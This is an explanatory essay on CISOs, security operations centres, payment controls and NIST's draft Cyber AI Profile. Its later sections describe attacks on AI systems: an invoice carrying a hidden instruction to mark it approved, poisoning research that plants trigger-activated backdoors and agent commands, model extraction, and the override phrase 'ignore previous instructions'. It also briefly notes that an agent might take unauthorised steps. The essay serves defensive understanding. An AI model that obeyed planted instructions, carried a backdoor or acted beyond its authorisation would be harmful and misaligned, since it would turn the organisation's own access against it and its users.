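# Security Operations Centres, Business-Process Controls and the CISO's Role in Securing AI

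## What a CISO, a security operations centre and a business control do

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's information security, which means keeping its data confidential, correct and available to the people who need it. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches the organisation's systems for signs of attack and starts the response. A business-process control is a rule or check built into ordinary work, such as a second approval before a payment. All three existed before companies began to train AI models or use them in payments, customer service and software, and all three now have to cover both the training and the use.

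### The CISO

The case usually cited first is Citicorp, the American banking group. In 1994 intruders got into the system its corporate customers used to move money between accounts. The Los Angeles Times (1995), working from an FBI agent's court papers, reported about 40 transfers between June and October, worth more than $10 million in total, to accounts in seven countries. SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, an interview with the man Citicorp hired afterwards, puts the total nearer $11 million and the final loss at $400,000. SecurityWeek dates the discovery to June, while the FBI's *A Byte Out of History* (2014) begins the case in July, when several corporate customers noticed $400,000 missing from their accounts.

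Citicorp's board told its chief executive to find someone to stop it happening again, and in 1995 the bank hired Steve Katz, who had led security at Morgan Guaranty, as its CISO. Katz remembered the recruiter's call as "the first time that title had ever been used", according to *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023), an obituary from ISC2, which certifies security professionals. *From Humble Beginnings*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, says only that he is "widely considered" the first.

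His first task was to visit the bank's 20 biggest customers and tell them what had happened. By SecurityWeek's account, the bank lost none of its customers. He then built a team of about 600 full-time and part-time staff and gave them a few questions to keep in mind, most of which an accountant could have written. Do you care who you do business with? Do you want to limit what they can lend, spend and trade? Do you need receipts? How quickly do you want to hear about a problem?

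A CISO today writes the security policy, agrees with the rest of management which risks to reduce and which to accept, spends the security budget, checks suppliers, and answers to the board after a breach. The chief information officer (CIO), whose post is about a decade older, usually runs the computers, and in many companies the CISO reports to the CIO. Katz thought this was a mistake because the CIO's job is to bring in new systems, security often slows that down, and the CIO can fire the CISO. Katz would have preferred the title "chief information risk officer" and to report to the chief risk officer or the chief executive.

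### One alert, from log to review

SOCs most often sit under the CIO or the CISO, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE recommends that executives sign a charter for the SOC so that other departments cooperate with its requests. Some companies hire a provider instead of running their own SOC. *Security Operations Centers*, a practitioner's blog post, estimates that small and medium-sized firms that have a SOC team at all rarely have more than six people in it, and that those people often look after the firewalls too.

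The vocabulary comes largely from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. An incident is an occurrence that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that breaks (or is about to break) the law, security policy or the rules on acceptable use. An incident can therefore happen without a break-in. Incident response means limiting an incident's damage, removing its cause and restoring what it harmed.

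The publication is deliberately not a manual, because its authors think the details now change too fast for one document to cover. The details here come from an invented case. A clerk who pays suppliers at a pump manufacturer types her password into a fake sign-in page, and somebody uses the password that night.

A mail service logs the account, time, device and network address of every sign-in, as well as every change to a mailbox setting. Security staff call these records telemetry. One night, the log shows a sign-in to a clerk's account at 02:14 from a country where the clerk has never worked. At 02:21, it shows a new setting that copies every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address. Neither entry proves that someone has broken into the account, because people do travel and forward their mail.

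A detection rule is a condition that a specialist has written in advance. One such rule raises an alert if an account signs in from a new country and sets up forwarding to an outside address within the hour. A looser rule would catch more intruders, but it would also raise more false alarms about employees who are travelling. *Security Operations Centers* describes how analysts who face too many false alarms investigate each one less thoroughly.

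The rule runs in the security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from many systems, connects related entries and raises alerts from them. The sign-in and the mailbox setting may be in different logs, and only a system that holds both can connect them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) has written guidance on these platforms for executives. It argues that the data would otherwise be scattered and that responders need a record of what happened, as reported in GovTech Review's *ACSC releases advice on implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). But somebody has to choose which data to collect. Too little leaves evidence missing, and MITRE warns that too much overwhelms both tools and analysts. Responders regularly find that the log they want wasn't kept because it was too expensive to store.

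Next a first-tier analyst triages the alert, which means deciding whether to close it as harmless or pass it on for investigation. The rule may have misfired (a false positive), it may have fired correctly on something innocent (a benign positive), or the attack may be real. The analyst checks whether the clerk is travelling, sees that the device is new to the company, and passes the alert on. Alert triage is quick, repetitive work, and firms now give some of it to AI.

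Someone declares an incident once the facts meet the company's written criteria. Nelson and colleagues recommend ranking incidents by factors such as how critical the asset is, how far the attacker has got and how easily the company could recover, rather than handling them in order of arrival. An incident involving a mailbox full of supplier invoices ranks near the top.

The investigator now puts the events in order, looks for the cause, preserves the evidence and checks whether other accounts show the same signs. The fake sign-in page had gone to eleven colleagues, and two more of them had typed in their passwords. A hasty investigator would have missed those two, and Nelson and colleagues warn that an incident can then continue indefinitely on other targets.

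Containment means stopping the spread. The SOC blocks the three accounts and ends their open sessions. Software can do some of this automatically, though NIST recommends that staff also be able to choose the action manually. Some organisations leave an intruder in place for a while, in an isolated area, to gather evidence. NIST calls the delay potentially dangerous and advises the team to consult its lawyers first. Blocking a clerk's email account causes little disruption, but taking the payment system offline stops the company paying anybody, so that decision may belong to the leadership. Eradication follows, which here means deleting the forwarding setting and resetting the passwords.

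During recovery, the clerk gets her account back once someone has checked that her laptop is clean. If the attacker had damaged files, staff would check the backups for tampering and then restore the files from them. The last step is an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons. When NIST published the previous version in 2012, most incidents were over in a day or two, and staff could leave the lessons until the end. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues want people to share each lesson as soon as they have it.

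The SOC has done its job, but the intruder read the invoices between 02:14 and the block and now knows which supplier is due to be paid next. The fraud that follows requires only an email and no further access to the company's machines.

### The controls on a purchase payment

Suppose a plant engineer asks to buy £48,000 worth of steel from the supplier. Her manager can approve purchases only up to an approval limit of £10,000, so the purchasing software sends the request to a director whose limit is £100,000. A buyer issues the purchase order, and the warehouse records what arrives. The clerk compares the supplier's invoice with the order and the warehouse's record, and prepares a payment only if all three agree. A colleague then releases the payment at the bank.

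Nobody in that chain can complete a purchase alone. Splitting a task so that no single person or system can carry it through is called segregation of duties. A buyer who invents an order still needs someone in the warehouse to record a delivery that never came. The arrangement fails if the two collude. It also fails, probably more often, if the director approves requests without reading them.

These are preventive controls, which apply before the money leaves. Detective controls find problems that the preventive ones missed. For example, at the end of the month someone outside the payments team compares the bank statement with the company's ledger, and a report lists any invoice the company seems to have paid twice. In 1994, Citicorp's customers did the job of a detective control when they checked their balances and found $400,000 missing.

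The intruder now emails the company under the supplier's name, quoting the right invoice number and asking for payment into a new bank account. Most of the controls don't stop the payment, because the steel is real, the price is right and the director's approval is genuine. A narrower preventive control can stop it. Before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, an employee rings the supplier on a number already on file, and a second employee approves the change. If they skip the call, the month-end comparison will not help, because the ledger and the bank statement both show that £48,000 went out. The company learns of the fraud when the supplier asks where its money is. The SIEM is also unlikely to have raised an alert, since a properly signed-in clerk made an ordinary payment.

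Most of these rules now exist as software settings, which someone could change. If an administrator can raise the manager's limit to £1 million on Friday and restore it on Monday, the limit offers little protection. Auditors therefore test two further groups of controls. Access controls govern who can sign in and what they may do. They follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. An auditor will look for leavers whose accounts still work, or for one account that can both create a supplier and release a payment. Change controls govern alterations to the software itself. Each change must be requested, tested and approved, and the programmer who wrote it does not put it live alone. The auditor picks a sample of the year's changes and checks the paperwork to confirm that approval came before each change. This testing is routine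 in the United States because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of listed companies to report every year on their controls over financial reporting.

In most companies the finance director owns the payment rules. The CISO has a large say over access but less over the rest of the chain.

### The parts of an AI system

A company that builds or uses AI has more to protect than mailboxes and ledgers.

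| Part | What it is | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images or records from which a model learns | Steal private records, or alter the data |
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | Copy them and run the model elsewhere |
| Training and serving machines | The computers that train the model and run it for users | Sabotage a training run, steal the weights, or use the computing power |
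| Prompts and outputs | What people and programs send to a model, and what it returns | Read confidential material, or plant instructions in it |
| Agents, with their tools and credentials | AI models that take actions in several steps towards a goal, the programs they can use, and the passwords and keys they hold | Turn an agent's legitimate access to the attacker's ends |

How much of this a CISO has to handle varies a good deal. A laboratory that trains its own models has to defend every row, while a manufacturer that rents a model from a provider mainly has to defend the last two and trust the provider with the rest.

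Prompt injection means placing text in material that a model reads so that the model follows the text as an instruction. Without needing a password, someone could add a line in white type to a supplier's invoice instructing any model that reads it to mark the invoice as approved.

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. Someone who adds doctored examples to a fraud filter's training data might teach it to pass any invoice with a certain mark, and the filter could look normal on everything else.

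An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by taking a step towards its goal that nobody authorised. Under NIST's definition, this can also be an incident because it may violate the company's policy.

### Three points of disagreement

Most security professionals would accept much of the above, but they disagree about how to apply it to AI, starting with what to monitor. A SOC can log an agent's sign-ins and network traffic, as it does the clerk's. It can also collect the agent's prompts, each use of a tool, and the reasoning text that some models write before they act. Each additional record costs money to store, and someone has to spend attention reading it.

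They also disagree about where to place the control. One could train the model to ignore instructions hidden in an invoice, restrict the machines and networks it can reach, or leave the model unchanged and arrange the work so that an agent that prepares a payment can never release it.

Nelson and colleagues recommend that a company's policy specify in advance which roles may disconnect or shut down its technology. That is fairly easy to write for a mail server, but harder for an AI agent that answers half the company's customers. If the agent starts to misbehave, the night analyst may see it first, but the head of customer service depends on it, the CIO runs it, an outside provider may have built it, and the CISO will have to explain what happened to the board.

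## The view that existing security programmes can be extended to AI

A company that buys its first AI model usually already has a security programme, with an inventory of its machines, access rules, an incident plan and someone to watch the logs. Many security professionals think the company should add AI to that programme rather than build a second one. They point out that a model is a large file that software loads onto a server, that the server sits on a network, and that people and programs reach it through accounts and keys. When a thief steals one of those keys, the company responds as it always has, by cancelling the key and checking what the thief used it for.

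Victoria Pillitteri of NIST told a workshop that AI systems are in many ways "just smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra", according to OODA Loop's *NIST’s AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*. When announcing its first workshop on the subject, in 2025, NIST had said that advances in AI do not necessarily require fundamental changes to how organisations handle cybersecurity. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), a paper for people who comment on its drafts, gives the example of encryption, which a company applies to model weights in the same way as to any other stored data.

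The best argument for the view is that a separate AI security programme would duplicate work and leave gaps. Suppose a company gives AI its own security team, with its own inventory, access rules and incident plan. When an engineer leaves, the main team closes her email account the same day, but the AI team, which keeps the list of model keys, doesn't hear about her departure until three weeks later. Both teams send the same cloud supplier a questionnaire. If an intruder gets in through a mailbox and then copies the AI system's customer records, each team logs only part of the attack, and no SIEM holds the full record.

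Those who hold this view accept that AI changes some things. Extending an existing programme requires going through it line by line and marking what AI alters, which NIST has been trying to do since early 2025.

### NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 is voluntary guidance that companies use to organise their security work. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the whole framework and notes what AI changes. NIST published it as a preliminary draft, Internal Report 8596, on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The Profile leaves AI undefined so that it can cover search engines and old rule-based expert systems as well as language models. As a result, many entries are very general.

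The framework divides security into six functions:

- Govern: set policy, assign responsibilities and manage suppliers.
- Identify: find out what the organisation has and what could go wrong with it.
- Protect: put safeguards in place, such as limits on access.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks.
- Respond: act on an incident.
- Recover: restore what the incident damaged.

The functions divide into categories and then into 106 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result without prescribing a method. For example, the result for ID.AM-02, in the asset management category of the Identify function, is that the organisation keeps an inventory of its software, services and systems.

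Megas and colleagues give every subcategory three columns, one for each focus area. Secure covers protecting the company's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers. Defend covers using AI in security work, such as sorting alerts, and the risks of doing so. Thwart covers attackers' use of AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails. The focus areas overlap in practice, since a company that buys an AI tool to sort its alerts also has to secure the tool.

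Most of the entries are short. Under GV.RR-02, on roles and responsibilities, the general advice is "A human is assigned responsibility for the actions of an AI system." Under GV.SC-05, on supplier contracts, the advice in the Defend column is for companies to make vendors "disclose both model and data scope, as well as incident support". NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides for a public meeting in April, includes the entry for PR.AA-01, on identities and passwords: "Give AI systems unique and traceable identities and credentials to better track their activity."

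Every column also has a proposed priority from 1 to 3, which doesn't measure difficulty. A 1 is high priority, to address first as far as resources allow. A 2 is moderate and comes next. A 3 is "foundational", which Megas and colleagues define as generally important but less urgent, and they insist that it doesn't mean low priority. They call the ranking subjective, based on expert judgement and observations in the field, and expect companies to change any number that doesn't suit their sector, threats or budget.

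| Subcategory | Result | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.RR-02 | Everyone knows who is responsible for which security risk | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| GV.SC-05 | Supplier contracts contain security requirements | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| GV.SC-07 | The organisation tracks the risks each supplier poses | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ID.AM-02 | The software inventory is current | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ID.RA-01 | The organisation finds and records its vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
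| PR.AA-01 | The organisation manages identities and credentials | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Many entries in NIST's Cyber AI Profile consist of little more than the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". NIST uses it where it found nothing peculiar to AI and considers the existing programme sufficient. The phrase appears in 18 of the 31 entries in the Secure column of the Govern table. This is fair support for the view, but the profile is based on a literature review, specialists' advice and public working sessions, and it does not compare companies that extended their programmes with companies that started afresh. More than 6,500 people had joined NIST's community of interest by December 2025, and people who sign up to help adapt a framework probably already favour it.

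The phrase is rarer where the draft covers risk assessment. Finding vulnerabilities, recording threats and estimating their likelihood and impact each get a 1 in all three columns because, according to the draft, AI brings new classes of weakness, such as inputs crafted to mislead a model. Under ID.RA-07, which covers managing changes, Megas and colleagues warn that even a small change to an AI system may introduce risks that nobody can foresee. Although a company can patch most software, they write that some vulnerabilities are inherent in a model or its training data and so are hard to fix once found.

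### A bank's customer-service assistant

Suppose a bank puts an AI assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a supplier's model, which the bank accesses over the internet with an API key. The bank writes the assistant's instructions, gives it a folder of help articles, and connects it to the account system so that it can look up a signed-in customer's recent transactions and freeze a lost card.

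The bank does the work under Govern before connecting the assistant. It names a person, in this case the head of customer service, to be responsible for what the assistant does. It records that customers will depend on the assistant to freeze cards, tells the teams concerned, and keeps enough telephone staff to take over if the assistant fails. Megas and colleagues ask for such backup plans because they regard AI output as unpredictable.

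Most of the remaining effort goes into the supplier contract. On this view, that is ordinary contract work with a longer supply chain, since the supplier may rent its computers from someone else and its training data have their own origins. Before signing, the bank would check how the supplier trained and tested the model, and read the terms on who owns the data and what anyone may do with it. This bank mainly needs to know whether the supplier may store customers' messages or train on them, how much notice it gives before replacing the model, how soon it reports a breach, which logs it will hand over, and when it deletes the bank's data after the contract ends. A small bank may find that a large supplier won't negotiate any of this, and can then only choose among the standard terms on offer.

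Under Identify, the bank adds the assistant to the same inventory as its other software. For AI used in defence, Megas and colleagues want the inventory to list models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data, along with their connections and permissions. The same list suits the assistant. The bank would record the model's version, the key and who can use it, the help folder, and the two actions the assistant can take in the account system. If the supplier announces a flaw in that version, staff can see within minutes which services use it. An entry with only the product's name and renewal date would be of little use in an emergency like this.

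Some AI will be missing from the inventory. Suppliers add AI features to software the bank bought years ago, and these features are not always easy to identify. Employees also use AI tools that nobody approved. This practice, known as shadow AI, was raised as a concern at NIST's workshop in January 2026. An adviser might paste a customer's complaint into a free chatbot to get a draft reply, giving the customer's details to a company that has no contract with the bank.

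The bank can look for this in records it already has. Its web logs show visits to chatbot sites, its expense claims show subscriptions, and its sign-in system shows which outside applications employees have connected to their work accounts. None of these would reveal an adviser photographing her screen with her own phone. A ban without an alternative probably encourages that, so the bank would do better to offer an approved tool when it announces the ban.

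Access falls under the Protect function. The assistant gets its own account, so that anyone reading the logs can distinguish its actions from an employee's. The entry for PR.AA-01 lists controls that the bank may already run, including AC-2 in NIST's catalogue, which covers creating, reviewing and closing accounts. Under least privilege, the account can read transactions and freeze a card, but it cannot unfreeze one, change an address or move money.

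The bank's account system should confirm which customer has signed in before it returns anything to the assistant. The bank could instead instruct the assistant to show customers only their own records, but a customer might get round that instruction with a well-worded message, a risk that a team used to ordinary software may overlook.

For Detect, the bank sends the assistant's logs to its SIEM. Megas and colleagues suggest, under ID.AM-03, that companies sort their network traffic by whether it comes from employees, ordinary automated jobs, the company's AI tools or outside the company. Because the assistant has its own account, the bank can separate the assistant's requests from other traffic and write rules about them. One rule could raise an alert if somebody uses the assistant's key from an address that isn't the bank's, and another if the assistant opens two customers' records in a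 single conversation. First-tier analysts can triage both alerts with their existing skills.

They will find the conversations themselves harder. A customer can mislead the assistant without breaking into anything, and often only the text of the conversation would show how. But that text is full of private details, so the bank has to decide whether to keep it, for how long, and who may read it.

Suppose that on a Friday evening an engineer leaves the key in a public code folder, and an alert shows someone abroad using it. Under Respond, the analyst cancels the key, which also takes the assistant offline, so the telephone staff take over. The thief may only have run his own questions at the bank's expense, or he may have opened stored conversations, and only the supplier's records can show which. For this reason, companies should include suppliers in their incident planning under GV.SC-08.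 If the contract doesn't oblige the supplier to answer at the weekend, the bank waits until Monday to learn whether it has to notify its customers.

The bank could also follow the recommendation in the Defend column to define in advance the "conditions for disabling AI autonomy". In a less serious incident, staff could disconnect the assistant from the account system and leave it answering questions about opening hours.

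Recover means restoring the assistant to a condition the bank trusts. With most software, staff reinstall the last good version. The bank can do that with its own instructions and help articles if it kept earlier versions, as Megas and colleagues advise. It may not be able to do so with the model, because the supplier may have withdrawn the old one. Megas and colleagues also note that it can be difficult or impossible to predict what a change to a model will do without making the change and testing the result. So, unlike in a recovery plan for a mail server, the bank needs a stock of test conversations to run before it reconnects the assistant, including some in which customers try to see other people's accounts.

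### From results to controls

The bank would learn from the Profile that it needs to manage the assistant's credentials, but not how to set up the account. NIST is writing a companion series for that purpose, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. An overlay is a set of controls selected from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls (which includes AC-2), and adapted to a particular kind of system. To write one, NIST picks a typical use of AI, assesses its risks, tailors the existing controls to them, and looks for risks the controls do not cover.

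The overlays rest on the same premise as the Profile. NIST predicts in its slides that the controls for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". It also assumes that the company already has an organisation-wide security programme, knows the catalogue, has controls in place and has a process for checking that they work, whereas a firm with a part-time IT provider has very little to extend.

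NIST plans an overview and four volumes, on predictive AI, generative AI, the development of AI systems, and agents. In April 2026 it was drafting the overview and the volume on predictive AI, which is easier to write and covers models that produce a score or a forecast, such as a bank's fraud filter. The customer-service assistant writes text and takes actions, so the bank would need the volumes on generative AI and agents, which were due later in a schedule that ran to early 2027.

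The British government wrote a separate document for AI, the voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, has based a standard on it. A firm can adopt the code without knowing the American catalogue, but it still has to match the code to the controls it already runs. Otherwise it could end up with the second programme that this view warns against.

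### The objections to the draft

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, at a workshop on 14 January 2026 and in writing. Few people seem to have objected to the project. Commenters on the earlier concept paper had told NIST (2025) to extend existing frameworks rather than create new ones, and the workshop's participants supported the Profile too. They wanted more examples, especially of AI agents, but they also asked NIST to avoid guidelines so specific that they would soon be out of date. They also asked for a version they could filter, such as a workbook, understandably, since the tables fill more than 70 pages. NIST acknowledged that how to handle accountability for the security of AI was still an open question.

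The priorities drew much of the criticism. Commenters couldn't tell how the numbers were chosen, or what it meant for one subcategory to have different numbers in different columns. For example, GV.RR-02 gets a 3 under Secure, for deciding who answers for an autonomous system, but a 1 under Defend, for assigning responsibility for AI-driven defence. GV.SC-07 is confusing in another way, because it gets a 1 under Secure even though, according to the document, the method of handling supplier risk stays largely the same.

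In April 2026 NIST proposed four options: keep the three priority levels and define them better, add a fourth level for things to do first, replace the priorities with a scale showing how far AI differs from traditional security in each subcategory, or drop the priorities altogether. It preferred to drop them, arguing that priorities differ between a hospital and a shop, might clash with those in other profiles a company uses, and would soon be out of date. It was also concerned that a security team seeking money for something marked 3 may have to explain why national guidance ranks it last.

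The worry about budgets is sensible, but without priorities a small firm faces 106 subcategories with no indication of where to begin. NIST itself acknowledges that ranking helps organisations with limited resources. The scale of differences might have been more useful than ranking, because a CISO extending an existing programme mainly needs to know where existing controls are no longer enough, and the scale would have shown this for every subcategory.

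Commenters also disliked the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which they found ambiguous and thought could hide where AI does change the risk. Some argued that language models bring risks not fully covered by standard controls, including extraction of model weights, attacks through prompts, and risks in the training data. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for areas such as telemetry, agent privileges, and the tests a system must pass before it returns to service.

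NIST preferred a new phrase, "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is more modest, because it means only that NIST looked for such considerations and found none. But under the definition NIST preferred for the phrase, the existing programme's activities are still sufficient for AI systems, which a failure to find a difference doesn't establish. NIST had also drafted an alternative definition, in which it reminded companies to apply their safeguards to an AI system's outputs and actions as well as its components. That definition would have been more useful to the bank, whose assistant can do harm by what it tells a customer or by freezing the wrong card.

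NIST held two more sessions. The first, on 5 May, covered agents and zero trust, the principle that a system should not trust a connection merely because it comes from inside the network. The second, on 12 May, covered formats, roles, supply chains and AI bills of materials, which list the models, data and software that go into a product.

All of these were proposals. NIST had planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026. In August it issued reports on its two workshops. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) covers the January meeting. In November the project page, by then titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered the preliminary draft of December 2025. NIST had replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence (SI)" in most of the page's text, including "Generative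 SI" for chatbots and image generators, but the link to the draft kept the old name. A company that builds on the Profile at this stage is working from a draft that NIST warned might change significantly.

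## The view that attacks on models need defences of their own

The bank with the customer-service assistant probably also runs a fraud filter, a model that scores every card payment and blocks those that look fraudulent. Over a few months, a gang works out which kinds of payment get a low score and makes only those. The servers stay up, every payment arrives through the usual channel, and the filter's account does only what the bank set it up to do. The SIEM's rules are written to detect odd sign-ins and large data transfers, so they raise no alert. When fraud losses rise, the bank asks its data scientists to retrain the filter, and it may not occur to anyone to call the SOC.

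Many specialists in AI security think models need defences of their own. Existing security programmes mostly look for people who have got in where they shouldn't be, but someone who attacks a model can often stay where he is allowed to be, as a customer, a contractor or the author of a web page. IBM's *From SOC to AI-SOC* makes the argument forcefully, though IBM sells SIEM software and the article gives no incidents or figures. IBM argues that SOCs lack the records to tell an attack from drift, which is a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. They also lack the authority to intervene in training, so staff treat an attack as an engineering problem until it has cost the business money.

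### How ready companies were

The complaint predates ChatGPT. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed model builders and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations with usable answers, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction says 25 of 28, which doesn't match its findings.) Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst worried about phishing and malware and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Others assumed that their cloud provider, or the big companies behind popular software libraries, had already dealt with the problem. The interviewers all worked at Microsoft. Most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, so companies in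 other fields were probably no better prepared.

Recent studies are a poor basis for comparison with the 2020 interviews. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, modelled their study on those interviews but surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited through a conference in 2023. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum report from 2025, in which 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. That is a higher share than 3 out of 25, but sending a supplier a questionnaire is much easier than defending a model in use. The questionnaire may not help much either. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), a set of interviews with people in industry, one participant complained that current ISO standards don't address threats specific to AI,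 and so couldn't assure clients that suppliers' AI systems were secure.

### Poisoned training data

Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt most, and ten chose data poisoning, more than chose any other. The attacker has to get material into the training data. For a language model, a web page may be enough, because developers train on text from the public web. Poisoning the fraud filter might require the help of a contractor who labels past payments as honest or fraudulent.

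Large language models used to seem safer from data poisoning than small ones. Researchers assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training text, and even a small percentage of a huge collection is impractical to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

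They trained models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another name for the weights). They trained each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

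Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The team wanted the model to learn a hidden response, known as a backdoor, in which it wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They chose gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour, because they could measure it without further training. They measured it by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is, token by token. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

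The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so the extra clean text did not weaken their effect. Souly and colleagues found much the same when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a finished model, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

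The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into a product. In its account of the work, Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also thinks attackers were held back mainly by the difficulty of getting any documents into a particular training set, and much less by the number they needed.

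A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive later training. They poisoned the web text used to train three small models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. The smallest did so on 13.1%. On ordinary tests, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones.

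But poison made up 0.1% of the text in that experiment, which by the paper's figures is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the attack worked on the largest agent for only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Making an agent run a harmful command seems to take far more poison than making a model write gibberish. Later clean training may also help. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), it switched off a backdoor that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning. A company that buys a model can't count on this, because it rarely knows what went into the model or at which stage.

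The logs of a poisoned training run look like those of any other. The job starts on time, under the right account, and produces a model that passes its tests because the tests don't contain the trigger. A company that trains its own models can record where each batch of data came from, restrict who may change the labels, and keep old versions of the data so that it can retrain without a suspect batch. It can also screen the data, but Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, and their poisoned documents read like ordinary prose.

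### Crafted inputs and copied models

A gang can fool a bank's fraud filter by submitting payments and seeing which ones go through, without touching the filter's training data. In this kind of attack, which specialists call evasion, the attacker alters an input until the model misclassifies it, often in ways that a person wouldn't notice. The bank's log records a payment, a low score and an approval, just as it does for an honest customer.

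Kakkad and colleagues list several defences, including adversarial training, which adds crafted inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data. Others are filtering out suspicious inputs before the model scores them and stripping fine detail from inputs so that small alterations lose their effect. They describe these defences as proven, which seems too generous. Siva Kumar and colleagues had already pointed to research on how brittle the detection methods were, and adversarial training prepares a model mainly for the attacks its trainers anticipated. The bank can also make the gang's experiments harder by limiting repeated attempts on a card and never revealing the score.

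A rival or a criminal might copy the model without breaking in to steal its weights. The attacker needs only an account and enough money for many queries. They send inputs, keep the answers, and train another model on the pairs. The copy is approximate, but it may be good enough to sell or to practise on before attacking the original. A related technique uses the answers to infer what was in the training data, which for a bank may include customers' records.

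Copying a model does leave traces in the logs, because the account sends far more queries than most, or queries that cover the possible inputs too systematically. The usual defences are to cap queries and to return less detailed answers, such as "approved" instead of a precise score. Neither prevents copying. A patient attacker can spread queries over twenty accounts, and a cap low enough to stop this might also block the bank's largest legitimate customer.

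### Tampered model files

Many companies download models that others have trained, along with the software packages needed to run them. Someone who can alter a file on the way, or publish a lookalike under a similar name, can change how the model behaves. Some model formats can also carry code that runs when a server loads the file. In 2020, none of the organisations named a supply-chain attack as the one that would hurt them most.

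The defence is well established in ordinary software. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. The company compares the hash of its download with the one the publisher has announced. The announced hash should preferably come from a different place than the download, since an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace a hash stored beside it. The publisher can also sign the file with a secret key, creating a digital signature that lets anyone check who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. The company should repeat the check whenever a server loads the model, because somebody could tamper with the copy on the company's own disks.

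Both checks show only that the file is the one the publisher released. If the publisher trained the model on poisoned data, the signature will still be valid.

### Why prompt injection is hard to fix

Security professionals often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a flaw that web developers have known about for nearly 30 years. Websites use SQL to query their databases. On a badly written site, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL into a search box, and the database runs it as a command. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it can never run the text.

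In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A developer can keep a database's commands separate from its data, but a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's document as one sequence of tokens, with no firm boundary between them, and predicts the next token. Developers can mark the document as data or train the model to prioritise instructions, but these methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. Blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", the oldest method, fails because attackers can rephrase them in endless ways.

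David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely to succeed and less harmful when it does. He advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

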